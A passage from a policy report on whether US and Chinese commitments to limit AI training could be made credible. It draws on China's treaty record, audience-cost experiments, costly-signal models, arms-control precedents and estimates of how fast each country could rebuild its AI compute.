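| Hong Kong's autonomy | Yes, at once | Political control | Largely kept for years, then broken |

How much a promise required of Beijing explains these results better than how easily others could detect a breach. Beijing mostly kept the promises that required little of it, but it missed its purchase targets and took control in Hong Kong even though everyone could see both.

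Sovereignty also matters, but less simply than Hong Kong suggests. China rejected the 2016 arbitration award on the South China Sea, yet the political scientist M. Taylor Fravel found that it had offered concessions in 17 of its 23 territorial disputes since 1949, usually accepting less than half of the disputed land. Beijing seems more willing to compromise with a neighbour than to let outsiders judge what it considers its own affairs. That is a bad sign for inspections of Chinese data centres, although China has accepted chemical inspections.

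Six cases can't settle which of these explanations is right, and how they were chosen affects the answer. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that governments often comply with treaties because they only sign ones that require little they wouldn't have done anyway. China, for example, finished a series of nuclear tests before it stopped testing. The failures are on the list partly because they became famous.

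Simon Lester's *Does China Comply with Its WTO Obligations?* (International Economic Law and Policy Blog, 2019) distinguishes how China responds to WTO rulings from whether it follows WTO rules in general. A good record on rulings is weak evidence of compliance where nobody has challenged China's practices before a panel. The Congressional Research Service reports that some experts thought China's industrial policies were too pervasive for the WTO to deal with case by case.

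None of the promises Beijing has kept closely resembles a cap on AI training. A cap would require Beijing to give up a lot, and probably more as AI improved, and it would be difficult to check without access to Chinese sites. Beijing's record is therefore better evidence of whether it would honor an agreement on an incident channel than of whether it would honor a cap.

### Would anyone in China punish a broken promise?

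An audience cost is the political penalty a leader suffers at home or abroad for breaking a public promise. Jessica Weeks argued in *Autocratic Audience Costs* (2008) that dictators can face one at home too. This requires that senior figures can remove the leader and would object if he backed down, and that foreigners can see that he faces this risk.

Weeks looked at military disputes between 1946 and 1999 and measured how often the target of a threat or attack responded with military action. A target should resist less often if it believes its opponent won't back down. She found that targets resisted single-party states about as often as democracies, and resisted personal dictatorships more often. The measure is rough, because many of the disputes involved no explicit threat. The result is also less reassuring about China today than it was in 2008, because Xi has since removed the presidential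 term limit and purged senior generals, which makes it harder for his colleagues to punish him.

Jessica Chen Weiss argues in *Powerful Patriots* (2014) that Beijing signals it won't give way when it allows nationalist protests, because the crowds may turn against the government and are hard to suppress once they grow. Beijing let students demonstrate in 1999 after American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In 2001, when an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter, it prevented protests and released the American crew after 11 days.

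In survey experiments published in 2019, Weiss and Allan Dafoe found that Chinese citizens disapproved more of inaction if their government had first made an explicit threat to use force. But they approved of vague tough talk, even when no action followed.

This research is mostly about threats, whereas an AI limit is a promise of restraint towards a rival. Chinese nationalists might be angry if Beijing gave in to Washington, but they are unlikely to protest if a Chinese company trains too large a model, and censors could keep most people from hearing about it. Public opinion therefore adds more credibility to China's threat to retaliate than to its promise not to cheat.

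Pressure to comply is more likely to come from inside the state. Shaffer and Gao describe how WTO membership built up legal expertise in Chinese ministries, universities, law firms and companies, and tied key parts of the government into the international trading system. An AI agreement could create similar groups if it gave them something to lose, such as access to foreign chips. But these groups could only argue their case to the leadership, and the WTO specialists took years to emerge.

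### Who would carry out an AI limit

The Chinese officials who meet the Americans can't give orders to most of the bodies that would have to enforce a limit. China's foreign ministry led its delegation to Geneva in 2024, and the September 2026 dialogue took place within the trade talks. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* concludes that neither the foreign ministry nor the commerce ministry has the authority to align China's military, security services, industrial regulators and economic planners.

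A cap on training runs would probably involve the National Development and Reform Commission, which plans computing infrastructure, and the industry ministry, which handles technical standards. The Cyberspace Administration of China regulates online content and AI services. The armed forces follow AI through a separate system.

China also has no government body that both specialises in testing frontier models for danger and has authority over the rest of the system. The closest it has to America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation is a network of research institutes, some of which test models. The American centre has more testing expertise, but it can't order a company to do anything either.

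The membership of the Chinese delegation may reveal more than its opening statement. Asia Society singles out Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, whose posts give him influence over the internet regulator and the security apparatus. Another key figure is Ding Xuexiang, the vice-premier who oversees technology policy. If nobody close to either man takes part, the negotiators may be unable to deliver what they offer.

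Once China's top leaders make a decision, they have strong means of directing companies. In November 2020, regulators stopped the stock market debut of the financial company Ant Group, which would have been the world's largest, two days before trading was due to begin. AI developers must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration before they offer a chatbot to the public.

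But that system controls public services rather than training. The 2023 rules on generative AI exempt developers that don't offer their systems to the public in China, so a company could train a very large model for its own use without being subject to them. Beijing would need a new rule for training runs and a way to monitor the data centres. Companies might not cooperate fully. Asia Society reports that early efforts to inventory their data met resistance.

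Beijing's public statements in 2026 do not commit it to any such rule. It has agreed to hold the AI dialogue, set up the incident channel and, according to Xinhua, draw up an action plan for its wider relationship with Washington. A Chinese company could train a model of any size without breaking these commitments.

Even the incident channel could be fragile, because Beijing has often suspended talks to punish Washington over other disputes. It cancelled or suspended eight kinds of cooperation in August 2022, including military talks, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. In July 2024 it halted arms-control talks over American weapons sales to Taiwan. If it treated an AI channel the same way, the two governments could lose contact when they most needed it.

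### The Chinese case against Washington

Chinese officials and scholars often describe the United States as the less reliable side. A State Council white paper of June 2019 accused Washington of going back on its word three times during the trade talks. In May 2018, for example, the two governments promised in a joint statement not to fight a trade war, and ten days later the White House announced that it would go ahead with tariffs. Washington disputes part of this account, and the US Trade Representative's notice says that the 2019 tariff increase followed "China's retreat from certain commitments".

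Chinese officials also cite a joint communiqué of August 1982, in which the United States said it intended to gradually reduce its arms sales to Taiwan, but it has since approved some very large sales. American officials reply that the reduction depended on China's pursuing a peaceful solution. Ronald Reagan set out that condition in an internal memorandum. Beijing had not agreed to the memorandum, so it had little reason to treat the condition as part of the bargain.

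The Chinese case is fairly strong at the WTO. Econlib's *How Much Do the Chinese Fail to Comply with WTO* quotes Lester as observing that the United States and the European Union have ignored several rulings. In September 2020 a panel found that the first Trump administration's tariffs on China broke WTO rules. Washington appealed to the Appellate Body, which could no longer hear cases because the United States had blocked new appointments. The ruling therefore never took effect.

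Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) notes that a second round of the Geneva dialogue on AI never reached the agenda after Trump returned to office in 2025. It also criticizes mixed signals on chips. During the May summit, the US Trade Representative said that export controls were not a major topic, while Trump first said they had not come up and then said they had.

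When the Fudan commentary appeared in late May, Washington had reportedly approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200 chips each, but Nvidia had delivered none. Trump said China had chosen not to buy them because it wanted to develop its own. The commentary puts more of the blame on American conditions, including the revenue share and a requirement that the chips pass through the United States for testing. It says these conditions raised Chinese fears of tampering, and that Beijing is unlikely to build critical computing infrastructure on supplies it considers unstable.

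The commentary calls chips a "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity" in the AI talks. Washington did badly by that standard when it tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen summit. It broke no agreement, however, because it had not promised to leave the controls unchanged.

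## Attaching a political price to breaking the promise

If Trump had said on television that he would leave the chip controls alone, tightening them before the Shenzhen summit would probably have hurt him with voters, other governments or both. This kind of penalty is easy to arrange, since a leader only has to make the promise in public. But it restrains a government only if it outweighs what the government gains by breaking the promise.

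### Four kinds of costly signal

A government that intends to keep a limit can give the same speech as one that intends to cheat. The honest government may therefore send what political scientists call a costly signal, in the hope that a cheat wouldn't copy it. For years, political scientists mostly discussed two kinds of costly signal. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, distinguishes four by whether the government bears the cost now or later, and whether its later conduct changes that cost.

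| | Later conduct makes no difference | Later conduct changes the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Paid now | Sunk cost | Reducible cost |
| Paid later | Installment cost | Tying hands |

Suppose Washington wants to convince Beijing that it will keep a cap on training runs. If it builds a school for inspectors, the money is a sunk cost, because Washington can't recover it whatever it does later. If it also signs a contract to run the school for ten years, the yearly payments are installment costs. A deposit that Washington gets back only if it complies is a reducible cost. If the president publicly promises to keep the cap, he ties his hands, because he faces a political penalty only if he breaks his word.

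Real measures usually combine these types of cost. In Quek's example, building a nuclear base in an ally's territory is a sunk cost and maintaining it is an installment cost. He notes that installments can create their own commitment problem, because a government may stop paying. For example, Congress could close the inspectors' school by cutting its funding in any budget.

Quek focused mainly on threats. For example, during the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy evacuated the families of American personnel from the base at Guantánamo Bay. The evacuation was disruptive, but it would have made a war less damaging for the United States, so it made his threat easier to believe. A promise of restraint needs the opposite arrangement, in which holding back makes up for the government's initial losses.

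Quek tested the four signals in experiments on 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Each person read that Country X had threatened Country Z with war over territory and had accepted one kind of cost. The cost was 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant "extremely costly". People then rated from 0 to 6 how likely X was to carry out the threat.

| Signal | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
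| Sunk cost | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tying hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment cost | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible cost | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

Small costs did not increase credibility unless the side bearing them could recover them. Even a large cost paid in installments made no statistically clear difference compared with no cost. These results are a reason for governments not to rely on token gestures.

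The results are less informative about which signal is best. When none of the four threats carried a cost, ratings averaged 4.45 in the tying-hands experiment and 3.11 in the reducible-cost one, so the wording alone seems to have shifted ratings by more than a point. At the highest cost, the two signals received almost the same rating.

### How large the penalty has to be

Patell and Guest model these signals in their work on American restraint. In the model, the United States will get a decisive advantage. It is either restrained and gains nothing by exploiting that advantage against its rival, or aggressive and gains *V* by doing so. Only the United States knows which it is.

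1. Washington sends a signal of restraint that carries a cost *m*.
2. The rival sees the signal and decides whether to attack first. A war costs each side *c*, and the game ends.
3. If there was no attack, Washington gets its advantage and decides whether to exploit it. If it holds back, both sides get 0.

Suppose *V* is 100, *c* is 30, and the rival loses 150 if it is exploited, five times as much as it loses from a war. As in the earlier example, the rival will attack if it sees more than a 20 per cent chance of exploitation.

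Suppose that Washington commits itself to a penalty of 20 for breaking its promise. An aggressive government would still exploit its advantage, because it would come out 80 ahead after gaining 100 and losing 20. It would also make the promise, to avoid being attacked in the meantime. The rival therefore learns nothing from the promise. If it thought there was a 40 per cent chance that Washington was aggressive, it still thinks so and attacks.

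With a penalty of 100, the aggressive government gains nothing from exploitation, and Patell and Guest assume that it then holds back. The rival still can't tell which kind of government it faces, but it no longer needs to know. The condition is that *m* is at least *V*.

No sunk cost can distinguish a restrained government from an aggressive one, because an aggressive government would accept any sunk cost that a restrained one would. A restrained government would accept up to 30, the cost of the war it avoids. An aggressive one would accept up to 130, because avoiding the war also preserves its chance of winning 100. Installment costs fail for the same reason. A deposit works like a penalty, but it too would have to be worth 100.

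It might seem that some penalty would make the aggressive government give itself away by refusing to promise. In the basic model none does, because it can always make the promise and, at worst, keep it, which is better than a war. The two kinds of government separate only if an aggressive one also suffers a loss, *r*, from leaving its advantage unused, perhaps because it fears that the rival will catch up. The conditions are

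*m* ≥ *V* + *c* and *r* ≥ *c*.

With these numbers, the penalty must be at least 130 and the loss from holding back at least 30. An aggressive government would then rather fight at once than tie its hands, so the rival learns whom it is dealing with by going to war. A negotiator should prefer a penalty that restrains both kinds of government to one that reveals which kind the rival faces.

If *r* is smaller than the cost of war, such a penalty still exists, but it has to rise to *V* + *r*. If *V* is 100, an aggressive government that loses 10 by holding back has to face a penalty of 110. The penalty also has to be larger if the breach may stay secret. If the chance of exposure is 50 percent, a penalty of 200 deters a government only as much as a guaranteed penalty of 100.

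The same comparison works for smaller promises. If hiding an AI accident would save a government embarrassment worth 10, a penalty of 20 is enough to make it use the incident channel, provided others are likely to find out. Patell and Guest doubt that political penalties could come close to the value of a decisive advantage, especially after a power shift. They also wonder whether American voters would want to punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the breach benefited the United States.

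### What voters do to a leader who breaks his word

*Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz 2007) is the standard evidence on voters. Tomz gave more than a thousand American adults a story in which one country sends its army to take over a neighbour. Some read that the president stayed out, and others that he threatened to use force and then did nothing. In both versions the invasion succeeded and no Americans fought, but disapproval of the president was about 16 percentage points higher when he had made the empty threat. This gap was larger when he had escalated further before backing down.

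A sixteen-point penalty would frighten most politicians. But Trager and Vavreck (2011) point out in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* that Tomz didn't compare it with the political cost of going to war, so his experiment can't settle whether a president would carry out the threat. In Patell and Guest's terms, he showed that *m* is above zero, but not whether it is as large as *V*.

Tomz also studied threats, whereas an AI limit is a promise not to do something. If voters dislike inconsistency itself, they should punish leaders for going back on either. Levy, McKoy, Poast and colleagues tested this in *Backing Out or Backing In? Commitment and Consistency in Audience Costs Theory* (2015) by adapting Tomz's experiment. Americans did disapprove more of a president who had promised to stay out of a conflict and then went in. Quek found something similar in 2017. But when Makito Takei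 and Phil Paolino repeated the 2015 experiment, they found no penalty for breaking a promise to stay out. The evidence is weakest for promises not to act, which is the kind an AI limit would need.

Voters may also care more about the policy than the promise. Chaudoin (2012), in *Promises or Policies?*, asked Americans about trade restrictions and told some that these would break an international agreement. Learning this mattered mostly to people without strong views on trade. Voters who badly want America to win the AI race would probably forgive a president for breaking a cap, and those who fear AI would object even if the president had never promised one.

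Presidents can also offer excuses. Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz found that a president who backs down from a threat loses less support if he says that new information changed his mind. The obvious excuse for breaking an AI cap would be secret intelligence that China had broken it first, and almost no voter could check that.

The evidence on whether party loyalty also protects a president is more encouraging. Evers, Fisher and Schaaf (2019), in *Is There a Trump Effect?*, ran an experiment between Trump's first election victory and his inauguration. Republicans and Democrats punished him equally for making a threat and backing down. The experiment doesn't show whether Republicans would still do so after ten years of Trump, or whether they would mind his breaking a promise to Beijing.

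All these experiments concern leaders who break their own promises. In May 2018 Trump left the Iran nuclear deal, which Barack Obama had made and Trump had campaigned against. A CNN poll that month found that 63 per cent of Americans thought the country should stay in, yet Trump's approval rating barely moved. Leaving was consistent with his campaign, and staying would have annoyed many of his supporters. Audience costs are thus a poor defence against a type shift, because a successor who opposed the promise doesn't incur them. They are also weaker for a second-term president, who can't run again, although he may care about his party and his reputation.

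### What other governments do

Foreigners remember a country's promises even after it changes presidents. In *International Reputation Costs and Assurances*, Takei (2025) tested whether outsiders lose trust in a country that breaks a commitment to peace. In May 2024, he asked 1,515 American adults to imagine that either China or Japan had announced a massive military build-up in the 2030s. Half also read that the build-up departed from the country's earlier commitment. Everyone then rated how likely they were to believe that country's future commitments.

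Breaking a commitment seems to hurt a rival's standing more than an ally's. Learning of the broken commitment lowered China's average rating by 0.40 on a four-point scale and the share of people likely to believe China by 18 percentage points. For Japan, an American ally, the drops were 0.16 and 5 percentage points, and the 5-point drop was not statistically significant.

Takei also asked Americans whether they supported the change in policy, trusted the country's government and its citizens, and wanted to work with its government. But only three of these eight results, four for each country, showed a significant penalty, and Americans were not significantly less willing to work with either government. A Chinese leader might conclude that he could break a promise, lose some credibility and still negotiate with the United States.

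Patell and Guest slightly overstate the case when they cite Takei's experiment as evidence that audience costs can make assurances credible. Takei measured damage to a country's reputation abroad, whereas "audience costs" could suggest punishment at home. He also leaves open whether the prospect of such damage makes anyone believe an assurance.

In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) asked a national sample of Americans to imagine that China demanded a concession and promised to leave American forces alone if it got one. Respondents believed the promise more when China had a reputation for restraint, by about 0.34 points on a five-point scale, and less when China was more powerful, by about 0.18 points. The effect of reputation did not clearly depend on China's power.

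This is modestly good news for a strong state, because it suggests that good conduct can partly offset the fear its strength causes. But as Takei points out, China had also behaved more aggressively in the version where it had a bad reputation, so people may have been reacting to the aggression rather than the broken promise. China also did not have anything close to a decisive advantage in the story.

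Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, finds a similar problem in the attempts to stop nuclear programmes in South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran. Strong states get their way by threats only about a third of the time, and he argues that this is often because the target expects to be punished even if it complies. Making a threat more convincing also makes it harder for the target to believe the promise to hold back. If Washington used chip controls to push Beijing to accept a cap, it would have to persuade Beijing that the pressure would ease once China had signed.

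Leaving a treaty can also damage cooperation on other subjects. In *Damaged Relations*, Averell Schmidt argues that the damage falls mainly on the relationship between the state that leaves and the treaty's other members. If he is right, leaving a treaty between only the United States and China would do fairly little damage to a state's reputation, because the government with the most reason to punish the breach would be a rival that expected little help anyway. Adding Japan, Britain or the European Union as members would give Washington more to lose, and adding countries whose markets and goodwill China wants would do the same for Beijing.

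Polarisation in Washington may already have weakened American promises. In a survey experiment in Britain, Rachel Myrick found that people who read about American polarisation took a more negative view of relations with the United States. If an ally's public reacts this way, Beijing is unlikely to be more trusting. The experiment shows only a change in public opinion in a friendly country, though, and Chinese officials have more direct evidence in the agreements that American presidents have already left.

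### Would a rival notice the price?

A political penalty reassures Beijing only if Beijing believes it exists. Most experiments test whether people would punish their own leader, but Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, tested whether the other side would expect that punishment. In October 2025 they showed 1,404 American adults a story in which a foreign country wanted the United States to leave a military base. When its leader threatened to attack and then did nothing, the share of Americans who thought his own people would approve of him was 28.6 percentage points lower than when he had made no threat.

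The fall was similar whether the country was a democracy (27 points) or a dictatorship (30 points). The threat also made an attack seem more likely, by about the same amount in both. So Americans may not automatically dismiss a public commitment by Xi because he faces no election. But the question was only whether a dictator's people would disapprove, and the harder problem in China is whether they could do anything about it. An unnamed dictatorship is also a poor substitute for China, about which Americans already have firm opinions.

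Politicians seem to understand costly signals too. In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (2018), Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon tested members of Israel's parliament and found that both tying hands and sinking costs made a leader seem more determined to them.

Historians have found much less evidence of audience costs. Marc Trachtenberg examined a dozen crises between great powers and found little sign that audience costs played a crucial part in any of them. In *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011), Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard explain why they might be rare. Leaders like to keep their options open, so they seldom make threats so clear that backing down would be obvious. Voters care more about whether the policy is good, and about the country's honour, than about whether the leader does what he or she said. And authoritarian opponents don't seem to reason about American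 voters in the way the theory requires. Kennedy announced his blockade of Cuba on television, which should have made it harder for him to back down, but there is little evidence that Khrushchev gave much thought to American domestic politics.

Takei and his co-authors reply that historians are looking at the wrong cases. If everyone can see that backing down would ruin a leader, his opponent gives way early and there is no crisis to study. The crises that do happen tend to be those where the penalty was small. This is a reasonable point, but it makes the theory hard to refute with historical evidence, since the best evidence for it would be crises that never happened.

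Surveys avoid that problem by assigning the threat at random, but they leave out most of what would make bargaining over AI hard. Their stories tell respondents plainly that a leader broke his word. In a dispute over a training run, Washington would accuse Beijing of cheating, Beijing would deny it, and the public would have to decide whom to believe, as happened with the nuclear test that China allegedly carried out in 2020. Respondents also have nothing to lose and answer only once, while the two governments would react to each other for years. None of the stories offers a prize as large as a decisive advantage. Nobody can convert a 16-point fall in approval into the same units as that prize, so no survey of this kind could show that *m* is at least *V*.

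### Making the promise harder to wriggle out of

Clearer drafting would partly fix the vagueness that Snyder and Borghard complain about. No newspaper could report that a leader had broken a promise of a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", and Bessent's two versions of the military AI rule are little better. A cap set at a stated number of operations is much clearer. Publishing one joint text in both languages would also remove the excuse that the two sides' versions differ. If either leader insists on vague wording, or boasts of the deal abroad and keeps quiet about it at home, he is probably trying to limit the political damage he would suffer for leaving it.

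A law can also make a president repeat the promise. Under a 2015 act, American presidents had to tell Congress every 90 days whether they could certify that Iran was complying with the nuclear deal. Trump certified it twice in 2017, then refused that October, seven months before he withdrew. The requirement didn't save the deal, but his refusal was a useful warning that it was in danger. An AI statute could require the president to certify every quarter that the United States itself was complying, and require officials who know the facts to sign as well. Each false certificate would be a new lie, which is easier to explain to voters than a technical breach of a treaty.

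It may also matter who makes the promise. Sarah Kreps, Elizabeth Saunders and Kenneth Schultz argue in *The Ratification Premium* (2018) that hawks win support for arms control more easily than doves. When a president known for distrusting the enemy says an agreement is safe, people take that as a sign that it probably is. A dove might have signed even a bad agreement, so he needs hawks in the Senate to vouch for it, and they can demand something in return for their votes.

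The record fits this pattern reasonably well. The Senate approved Ronald Reagan's treaty banning intermediate-range missiles by 93 votes to 5. Jimmy Carter's second treaty on long-range weapons never reached a vote, though the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan was a major reason. In 2010 the Senate approved Barack Obama's New START treaty by 71 to 26, after he promised about $85 billion over ten years for the nuclear weapons complex.

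For AI, this suggests that Trump or another Republican could win support for a cap with fewer concessions than a Democrat. A Democratic president might have to fund military AI to win hawkish votes, and Beijing would see the spending as well as the promise. Hawks who had endorsed the cap would also find it awkward to attack it later. But that protection is limited. Richard Nixon signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and Ronald Reagan signed the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, and in each case another Republican president withdrew the United States about thirty years later.

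## Making a commitment slow, costly or impossible to reverse

Deadlines and physical changes protect a commitment against a change of leaders better than political penalties do, because they can outlast everyone who agreed to them. The United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019, for example, but the 846 missiles it had destroyed under the treaty were still gone. A political penalty works only if voters or foreign governments still care about the promise when a leader breaks it.

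The weakest of these devices only slow down a government that wants to break its commitment. Stronger ones make it lose something valuable if it does, and the strongest make breaking the commitment impossible.

### Notice periods

The Washington Naval Treaty required a country to give two years' notice before leaving. Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, so it stayed bound until the end of 1936. Its designers had already started work on the *Yamato*, the heaviest battleship ever built. Japan laid the keel in November 1937, and the ship entered service in December 1941, seven years after the notice. By then the US Navy had two new battleships.

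Under the Paris climate agreement, no country could give notice of withdrawal for the first three years, and withdrawal took effect a year after notice. Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, but it remained a member until November 2020. The delay did not keep the United States complying, because Trump stopped carrying out the agreement on the day of his announcement.

North Korea found a way around the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's requirement of three months' notice before withdrawal. It gave notice in March 1993, then suspended it one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. When it announced in January 2003 that it was leaving after all, it had only one more day to wait. Inspectors had kept about 8,000 used fuel rods under seal, but the rods were still in the country. North Korea extracted plutonium from them within months and tested a weapon in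 2006.

Six months' notice of withdrawal would add less delay under an AI cap than it did under limits on battleships, because a developer could spend those months collecting data and installing chips, then start the forbidden training run on the day the cap ended. A stronger clause would also prohibit those preparations.

### Destruction and dilution

Governments have also destroyed things that they would have needed in order to go back on their word.

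| | Amount | Period | Time to restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warships, Washington Naval Treaty | 66 in the opening American proposal, about 1.9 million tons | 18 months | About four years for each new battleship |
| Missiles, 1987 treaty | 2,692 | Three years | 16 days to a first American test, over three years to a first battery |
| Chemical weapons | 72,304 tonnes, declared by eight countries | 1990 to 2023 | Probably months for small amounts |
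| Russian weapons uranium | 500 tonnes, enough for about 20,000 warheads | 1995 to 2013 | Three to four years |

Many of the 66 warships were unfinished or only planned. The treaty let the United States and Japan turn four of the hulls into aircraft carriers. Two of them, the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*, took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor. The treaty had limited the most important kind of ship of its day, but by 1941 aircraft carriers mattered more.

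The missile treaty had a similar gap. Sixteen days after it ended, the United States fired a cruise missile from land to a range the treaty had banned. It could do this quickly because the treaty had never covered missiles on ships, so it could use a version of the navy's Tomahawk. But the army didn't receive its first full battery until the end of 2022.

The chemical weapons ban also made members destroy or convert 97 factories, which removed the fastest way to resume making the weapons. But small amounts of a nerve agent are easy to hide or remake. In March 2018, less than six months after Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile, a nerve agent of Soviet design poisoned a former Russian spy in England. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied responsibility.

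The uranium deal came closest to being impossible to reverse. Russia diluted the uranium to fuel grade and sold it to the United States, where it produced about a tenth of the country's electricity. Once a reactor had burned the fuel, nobody could put it back in a warhead. Russia could have made new material, but replacing 500 tonnes from natural uranium would have taken all its enrichment plants three to four years. It also had little reason to, because it still owned hundreds of tonnes more and earned money from every shipment.

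A government can also destroy something that looks impressive but is easy to do without. In June 2008 North Korea blew up the cooling tower of its plutonium reactor in front of foreign television crews. In April 2013 it announced that it would restart the reactor, and by the end of August satellite images showed steam. Instead of rebuilding the tower, it had cooled the reactor with river water.

### From decision to restored capability

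The number of missiles or tons is therefore a poor measure of how firmly a state has bound itself. A better one is the time from its decision to break the promise until it has the capability again. Call this *R*. If the other side notices after a delay *D* and then needs a time *S* to respond, it is safe when

*R* − *D* ≥ *S*.

Suppose a country would need 18 months to rebuild its dismantled data centres. If its rival would notice after 4 months and need 12 more to match it, the rival would have 2 months to spare.

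Adding six months' notice raises *R* to 24 months only if the treaty forbids rebuilding during the notice period. If rebuilding can start at once, or if a government ignores the notice requirement, *R* is still 18 months.

A long *R* also makes cheating less tempting, because a state is unlikely to gain a decisive advantage if its rival will have caught up before it finishes.

### What exists for AI

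Most proposals for making AI commitments hard to reverse rely on existing technology or practices, but none of them is ready to use.

| Proposal | What exists today | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Principles in a model's specification | Published specifications and training that mostly works | Reliable obedience, and proof that nobody has altered the model |
| Assets in escrow | Accounts that third parties hold for states | A large enough sum and a holder that can resist a superpower |
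| Chips housed abroad | Large foreign data centres that companies use remotely | A neutral host with an agreed right to seize them |
| Automatic loss of assets | Remote locks and power switches | A trigger that both sides trust |
| Chips that refuse some uses | Operation counters and rough location estimates | Tamper-proof limits under joint control |
| Weapons that act only in defence | Range limits and locks on nuclear weapons | A machine that can recognise aggression |
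| Joint laboratory | Joint science projects such as the International Space Station | The laboratory and political support for it |

A model's specification is the document in which its developer describes how it should behave. Patell and Guest suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into it, so that the model would refuse to help threaten another state's survival. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish such documents, but users can sometimes get around the training meant to enforce them. Anyone who holds the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, can also train the refusals away cheaply. *R* is therefore probably a matter of days. Patell and Guest would add audits and a public procedure for changing the specification, which might embarrass a president who removed the principle but wouldn't stop him.

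### Deposits and hostages

In an escrow arrangement, an independent third party holds assets and returns them only if the owner keeps its promise. Under the 1981 agreement that ended the Iran hostage crisis, for example, a subsidiary of the Dutch central bank held $1 billion of Iranian money to pay American claims. Iran promised to top up the account whenever it fell below $500 million, but later stopped doing so.

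Russia's experience suggests how large a deposit might have to be. After it invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of its reserves, equal to about a sixth of its annual output. Nobody had designed those reserves as a deposit, and Moscow may not have expected to lose them, but it continued the war after they were frozen.

AI could make the problem of the deposit's size much worse. American annual output is roughly $30 trillion, so a $1 trillion deposit would be about 3 per cent of output. If AI made the economy ten times as large, the same deposit would be about 0.3 per cent, and losing it would hurt about as much as losing $100 billion would today. The gain from breaking the promise would probably have grown with the economy. Patell and Guest suggest raising the deposit over time, or using things that AI can't make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts.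 A deposit could also be a fixed share of something that grows, such as a fifth of a country's AI chips.

Returning the deposit on a known date also creates a problem, because an aggressive government can wait until the day after to act. Patell and Guest's most promising answer is to house chips in a country over which the United States has little control. American companies could keep using them remotely for as long as Washington kept its promise, so nobody would need to return them. If Washington broke it, the host could seize or destroy the chips. The host would have to act fast, because a state with a decisive advantage might take them back.

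Companies are already building abroad on this scale for commercial reasons. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* lists announced projects of 5 gigawatts in the United Arab Emirates and 3 gigawatts each in India and South Korea. But those projects do not serve as deposits. The Emirates, for example, depend on Washington for security and advanced chips, so Beijing could hardly count on them to seize American property.

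If the loss were automatic, it would not depend on a host brave enough to impose it. Patell and Guest give the example of a switch that would cut power to important military data centres if it detected an American first strike. The designers could make the loss temporary, for instance by locking the machines for a year. Nobody has built such a system. The closest precedent is a diplomatic one, the automatic return of United Nations sanctions under the Iran deal.

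### How long a country would need to rebuild its compute

If a country dismantles or exports half of its AI chips and later changes its mind, the time it needs to replace them depends mostly on how fast it can get new ones.

The research group Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. In January 2026, the group's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Its *AI chips* finds that the computing power sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. If the total grew at the same rate, it would reach about 38 million by the end of 2026.

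According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. That would give the United States about 27 million H100-equivalents and China a little under 4 million.

At this growth rate, the American total increases by half in just over five months. Buying back a missing half therefore takes just over five months too. For any share *s*, the time in years is

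ln(1 + *s*) / ln 2.5.

China would have much less new AI compute if it had to rely on its own factories. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. If Nvidia accounts for about 60 per cent of new compute, Huawei's output is at most about 540,000 H100-equivalents a year.

| Share given up | United States, sales keep growing | United States, sales stay at today's rate | China, only Huawei chips at 2026 output |
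|---|---|---|---|
| 25 per cent | 3 months | 3 months | 1.7 years |
| 50 per cent | 5 months | 7 months | 3.5 years |
| 90 per cent | 8 months | 12 months | 6.3 years |

These times leave out installation. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI took 122 days to fit out an empty factory in Memphis with 100,000 chips, so four extra months is a reasonable guess if power is available. If Huawei doubled its output every year, China would need about a year and a half, instead of three and a half years, to replace half of its chips.

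The United States could afford to rebuild its AI computing capacity. A data centre in Indiana, until recently the world's largest, has about 700,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI puts its capital cost at $35 billion, or $50,000 per H100-equivalent. At that price, replacing half of US capacity would cost about $675 billion, a little over 2 per cent of annual US GDP.

Exporting half of the chips might not restrain training at all. The half left at home would equal about 19 of those Indiana data centres, and the government could move chips from running chatbots to a forbidden training run. *R* would then be the time needed to reassign and connect the chips, probably weeks. Giving up existing chips therefore does little to support a cap on training unless it covers nearly all of them and new chips are also limited.

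The same sacrifice would also be far harder for China to reverse. If both countries gave up half of their chips under identical exit terms, the United States could recover in months, but China might need years. China would presumably ask for access to foreign chips if the deal collapsed, but the United States would refuse at that point.

Limits on new chips could last longer because no country makes advanced chips entirely by itself. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests that governments might deliberately keep production spread out so that no country can leave an agreement on its own. The most important suppliers outside the United States are now in Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, which would be more likely to help Washington than Beijing.

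### Chips that refuse

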